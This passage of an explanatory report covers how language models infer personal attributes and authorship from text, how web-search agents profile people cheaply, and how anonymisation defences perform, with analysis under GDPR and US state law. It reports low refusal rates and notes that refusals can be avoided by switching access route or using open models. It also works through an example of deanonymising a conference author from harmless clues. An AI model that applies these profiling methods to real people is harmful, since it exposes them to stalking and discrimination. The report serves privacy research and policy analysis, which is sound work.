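Attribute inference doesn't depend on this kind of exposure. A model can infer that a writer is in Doha even if it has never seen her writing before. Staab and colleagues checked whether the models had memorised the Reddit comments in their study, and found only a few common quotations and web addresses.

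### A stock of correlations for everyone

Earlier attackers had to get correlations from a model built for one task or from their own records. With a language model, people who hold no data can draw on correlations about places, ages, jobs and habits. *Hidden Signals in Language* (2026) suggests that such models may learn links between language and personal attributes without being designed to.

This also changes how to measure the attack. The language model does the imputation itself, so there is no separate model under attack, and the useful comparison is with what the attacker could have worked out by reading the text. *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023) argues against Staab and colleagues that humans can draw the same inferences, so language models only speed them up. But the speed matters, because few people had the time or money to profile every user of a forum by hand,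 even if they could study one person's posts. Staab and colleagues spent about 112 hours labelling their 520 users, or 13 minutes each, and they estimate that a model does the work in a 240th of the time at a hundredth of the cost.

Models that can search the web extend this. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, built a program that compiles a profile of a person from little more than their name and employer, in under ten minutes and for less than $3. Over 90 per cent of the facts it reported were correct. Many such facts are public, but the program can also combine harmless ones to infer more. In one example, a woman posts an acceptance email from a computer security conference with her name hidden, and later praises the food near campus. The site shows her city. If the city has only one university, the conference's public list of papers may reveal her name.

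The person affected can't protect herself by keeping her own records out of a training set, and no single developer can prevent the inference, since many models have learned that Doha has an Industrial Area. A stalker can use such an inference to work out which city to search, even if it doesn't count as a breach of confidentiality.

### Removing the clues

Organisations that release large collections of text usually delete explicit identifiers such as names, according to *AgentDoxx* (2026). Staab and colleagues tested more thorough removal, using a commercial Microsoft tool to delete every location, age, date, number and organisation it detected. GPT-4's accuracy at inferring location fell from 86 to 55 per cent. The table shows its accuracy by how hard the human readers found each inference.

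| Difficulty | Original text (%) | Anonymised text (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 85.0 | 43.9 |
| 2 | 78.2 | 59.2 |
| 3 | 77.9 | 64.2 |
| 4 | 84.2 | 52.6 |
| 5 (hardest) | 69.2 | 61.5 |

The tool worked best where people had stated the fact outright. It also helped at level 4, where readers had often needed to look up a name, such as that of a local event, because it removed those names. It was less effective against slang and context. The percentages in the last row differ by only one answer, with 9 and 8 correct out of 13.

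*Beyond PII* (2025) likewise found that tools which remove explicit details do little about indirect clues, such as a landmark that reveals a city. Newer defences use a language model. *AgentDoxx* describes one that repeatedly rewrites a text while a simulated attacker tries to infer the writer's attributes, and another that adds clues pointing to a false answer. *Localizing Text Anonymization for Trustworthy AI* (2026) argues that developers should judge anonymisation by whether an attacker can still identify people, not just by how many words it removes.

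Rewriting can also partly disguise an author. Desai and colleagues had Google's Gemini 4 Argon paraphrase texts to hide the author's style, then asked both Argon and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to name the author. Opus 5.5's accuracy fell from 17 to 10 per cent on Reddit comments and from about 41 to 15 per cent on a set of private peer reviews. The paraphrases kept the subject matter, which often helps identify a writer.

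### Do models refuse?

A model's developer can train it to decline such requests. In 2023, Staab and colleagues found that models from OpenAI and Meta refused none of their prompts, while Anthropic's refused 2.8 per cent and Google's 10.7 per cent. Many of the prompts Google's models refused contained comments on sensitive topics such as domestic violence, so a filter for those topics may have caused the refusals, rather than a privacy safeguard.

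Three years later, Desai and colleagues found refusals just as rare when they asked models to name a writer. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 refused more often than the other models tested, but on fewer than 2 per cent of texts. Fable 5.2 also sometimes answered that the author was "anonymous". It gave this answer or declined in writing 162 times, and only 50 of those responses mentioned privacy or the risk of a wrong attribution. Refusal rates for questions about age or income might differ.

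Refusals also depend on how the attacker reaches the model. Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments when Desai and colleagues used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, but for only 14 when they used Anthropic's developer API. An attacker can use the API or download an open model such as Llama 2, which refused nothing in the 2023 test.

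## How does data protection law treat inferred attributes?

Suppose an employer learns a worker's warfarin dose and uses the consortium's published equation to guess her VKORC1 genotype. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs personal data, which it defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Both the dose and the guess fit this definition. The guess is personal data even though it is uncertain, because the EU's Court of Justice read "any information" in *Nowak* (2017) to include opinions as well as objective facts. The employer needs a lawful basis for making the guess because it is a *controller*, the GDPR's term for whoever decides why and how to process personal data.

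The worker has this protection whether or not her record was in the consortium's dataset. But she has to find out about the guess before she can challenge it, and the GDPR doesn't apply to individuals, such as a curious neighbour, acting for purely personal reasons. She would be better protected if the law also bound the people who made and published the equation. Whether it does depends largely on whether a model can itself be personal data.

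### A model as a coded copy of its training data

Lawyers have usually treated trained models as intellectual property. The GDPR regulates the use of personal data to train a model and the use of the model on a particular person, but between those stages a company can sell or share the model without any obligation to the people in the training data. In *Algorithms that remember*, Veale, Binns and Edwards (2018) argued that the GDPR could also cover the model itself, because model inversion and membership inference can make it personal data.

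Veale and colleagues imagine an organisation that holds some facts about named people and has access to a model trained on other facts about some of the same people. If the organisation can invert the model, it can add the missing facts to its own records. They compare this to *pseudonymised* data, in which a controller has replaced names with codes and keeps the key elsewhere. The GDPR treats such data as personal because someone with the key can reverse the process. In their analogy, the model is the coded dataset and the organisation's own records are the key.

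Often one company holds the model and another holds the records. The argument that the model can still be personal data relies on *Breyer* (2016), in which the Court of Justice held that the information needed to identify someone doesn't all have to be held by one party. The test under the GDPR is which means of identification anyone is "reasonably likely" to use, given the cost, the time and the available technology. The fact that a person was in the training data is also information about her, so a model open to membership inference could be personal data too.

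The argument covers less than it might seem to, because Veale and colleagues define model inversion as working better on people in the training data than on anyone else. They cite the warfarin attack as an example, but that attack was only slightly more accurate for people in the training data. The argument fits the 2015 attacks on decision trees trained on survey data much better.

### What rights would follow?

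If a model were personal data, the people in its training data would gain rights over it. Veale and colleagues consider three of these rights and find problems with each.

The right of access normally lets a person obtain a copy of the data held about her. She would be unlikely to get a copy of the model, because that could expose everyone else whose data is in it, but she might learn more about where the model came from. A company that obtains personal data from another source must tell the people concerned what that source was. If contacting them would take disproportionate effort, it must protect their interests in other ways, such as publishing the information. Companies that buy invertible models might therefore have to name their suppliers publicly.

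The right to *erasure* would require the owner to retrain the model without the person's record or to edit the trained model. Retraining is expensive, and in 2018 methods for editing a model were at an early stage. Erasure would also achieve little for one person acting alone, since a well-trained model hardly depends on any single record. Veale and colleagues suggest that people could have more effect by requesting erasure together. Even then, a correlation as widespread as the one between VKORC1 and warfarin dose would survive unless most of the patients withdrew their data.

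The right to object is the hardest to apply. A model doesn't store people's records separately, so every query arguably uses all of them at once. On one reading, anyone whose data trained the model could block all use of it, which Veale and colleagues consider probably disproportionate. A person who wants to stop a company from applying the model to her can already object to the use of her data in the query.

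Model owners would also have new duties. If a company passed on an invertible model without a lawful basis and someone inverted it, the company would probably have committed a data breach. Owners might have to retire old models, because the GDPR limits how long a controller may keep personal data.

Veale and colleagues call this a "regulatory experiment" and don't recommend it as a basis for regulating algorithms. They find it arbitrary that people's rights should depend on a security flaw, since someone may have good reason to object to a model that nobody can invert. It would also be hard to prove that a model is vulnerable, because the regulator or the person affected would often lack the records needed to carry out the attack.

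### The European test for an anonymous model

In September 2024, Ireland's data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities, whether a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. The Board's answer, in EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), was no. National authorities have to decide case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if two things are very unlikely for every person in the training data, given all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use:

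- that someone could extract her personal data from the model itself, even as a matter of probability;
- that someone could obtain such data by querying the model, whether or not they meant to.

The GDPR doesn't apply to a model that is truly anonymous. According to the EDPB, if a developer broke the law in training a model but then made it truly anonymous, the unlawful training would not affect the model's later use. If a model is not anonymous, anyone who stores, shares or runs it is processing personal data and needs a lawful basis.

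The Board's test for whether a model is anonymous covers only people "whose personal data were used to train the model". The Board recognised that developers often design models to make inferences about *other* people, but it didn't count those inferences in the test. A model that revealed a genotype equally well for every patient in Europe could therefore expose millions of people outside its training data, and this would not make it fail the test.

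It is less clear how the test applies to members when the inference depends on a fact about the whole population, as it mostly does in the warfarin attack. Read literally, the test might prevent the dosing equation, and almost any other accurate model of people, from counting as anonymous. The Board can hardly have meant this, since it accepts that some models trained on personal data are anonymous. It recommends differential privacy and measures against overfitting, which both reduce what a model reveals about its members specifically. This suggests that the Board had something like the member gap in mind, but it does not specify a baseline.

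The footnotes don't resolve the question. To support its statement that people may be able to infer information from a model, the Board cites work on membership inference. But it also cites Creţu and colleagues' attack on correlations and Staab and colleagues' study of Reddit comments, neither of which requires a particular person's record to have been in the training data.

The Board also lists attacks that a developer might test against, with attribute inference, membership inference and model inversion as separate entries. It warns that passing such tests is evidence of resistance only to the attacks tried. That caution is justified, because the adapted face reconstruction attacks did much better against defended models. Authorities may expect more testing of a public model than of one that only employees can use. A developer who can't document effective measures may be in breach of the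 GDPR's accountability rule.

Even if a model is anonymous, the GDPR applies to the personal data that its operator collects while running it. The GDPR therefore protects the woman who typed her body mass index into the insulin service, whether or not her record was used to train the model.

### How much inference is too much?

The Board told authorities to start from an opinion on anonymisation that its predecessor, the Article 29 Working Party, adopted in 2014. Under that opinion, a dataset may be considered anonymous if no one can single out a person's record, link records about the same person, or infer information about a person. Otherwise, the controller has to evaluate the risk of identification thoroughly, and the Board considers that AI models are very likely to need such an evaluation.

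The Working Party described inference as deducing one attribute from others "with significant probability", but did not say how high a probability counts as significant or what to compare it with. Francis and Wagner point out that the opinion does not explain how to recognise excessive inference. Without a baseline, even a table showing that nearly all construction workers are men would seem to fail the third criterion.

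Regulators could read the criterion as a limit on the member gap or on the gain over imputation, since its wording fits both.

### When is an inferred trait sensitive data?

Article 9 of the GDPR gives extra protection to certain kinds of data, including data about health, genetics, ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, sex life and sexual orientation, but not to data about income. Controllers may not process the protected kinds unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or medical care. The European Data Protection Board left these rules out of its 2024 opinion, so the main guidance on inferred traits comes from the Court of Justice.

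The leading case, C-184/20, concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law. The head of a publicly funded body had refused to file a declaration of private interests, part of which the ethics authority would have published online. Declarations could name a spouse or partner. The name isn't sensitive in itself, but a reader could deduce the declarant's sexual orientation from it. In August 2022 the Court held that publishing data that could indirectly disclose a person's sexual orientation counts as processing sensitive data.

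Two later rulings extended this. In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court held that a social network can be processing sensitive data when it records its users' visits to other websites, if those visits reveal something such as a user's politics or sexual orientation. This applies even if the information is wrong or the company did not want it. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), the Court held that customers' orders for pharmacy-only medicines are health data, even when no prescription is needed. The Court considered it enough that the medicines were probably for the customer, even though they might have been for someone else.

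*Meta v Bundeskartellamt* also narrowed the exception for information that people have "manifestly made public". The person must have intended, "explicitly and by a clear affirmative action", to make the data available to everyone. Someone whose forum posts let a language model infer an illness she never mentioned would be unlikely to meet that standard.

These rulings protect people whether or not their data were in a training set, which makes them closer to Dalenius's idea of disclosure than to differential privacy. They also set no minimum probability for an inference. If a confident guess at someone's race from her surname and census block were enough, an ordinary list of names and addresses could be sensitive data. In all three cases, though, the sensitive trait followed from common knowledge about partners, websites or medicines. The Court has not yet said how far its reasoning extends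 to data that reveal a trait only to someone with a statistical model.

The employer's case is easier, because he actually makes the inference. Veale and colleagues note that a controller who uses machine learning to turn ordinary data into sensitive data needs a lawful basis for doing so, usually under the stricter rules. The warfarin dose he starts with is already sensitive, because it is health data.

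### Changes proposed in the EU

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to narrow the definition of personal data in its Digital Omnibus package. Information would not be personal data for an organisation that could not itself identify the person, even if someone else could. This would weaken Veale and colleagues' argument where one company holds the model and another holds the records needed to invert it, because the first company could say that the model was not personal data in its hands.

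According to IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*, the Commission linked the proposal to a September 2025 Court of Justice ruling that pseudonymised data are personal in some circumstances but not necessarily for every recipient. The company could therefore make a similar argument under current law.

The member states rejected the new definition of personal data. A compromise text from February 2026 removed it, and the negotiating position the Council of the EU agreed on 21 October keeps the existing one, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor had also opposed the change. The Council can't start final negotiations until the European Parliament adopts a position. *Digital Omnibus*, a notice from the Swedish business federation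 Svenskt Näringsliv, reported in early December that Parliament's talks had paused because its largest group, the centre-right EPP, was split. The GDPR's definition of personal data therefore remains unchanged.

### Inferences in US state law

Some US state privacy laws explicitly cover inferences. The California Consumer Privacy Act, which applies mainly to larger businesses, counts an inference as personal information if a business draws it from other personal information to profile someone's characteristics, such as predispositions or abilities. In 2022 California's attorney general concluded that people can ask to see these inferences, even those a business generated internally. The right to deletion is narrower, covering only information the business collected from the person directly.

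Since 2025 the same law has also stated that personal information can exist in AI systems "capable of outputting personal information". This is close to what Veale and colleagues proposed. The clause doesn't require the person to have been in the training data, so it could apply more broadly than the EDPB's test, depending on how courts read it.

Washington's My Health My Data Act (2023) covers health information that a company infers from other kinds of data, including by machine learning. The Act counts inferring health data as collecting it, so the company needs the person's consent unless it has to infer the data to provide something the person asked for. Colorado's privacy rules also generally require consent for inferences about traits such as health, ethnicity and sexual orientation.

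These laws apply to information inferred about a person, so they give the same protection whether or not that person's data was in the training set. But Washington's law excludes people acting in an employment context, so it might not protect a worker whose employer had inferred her genotype. California's law has covered employees since 2023.
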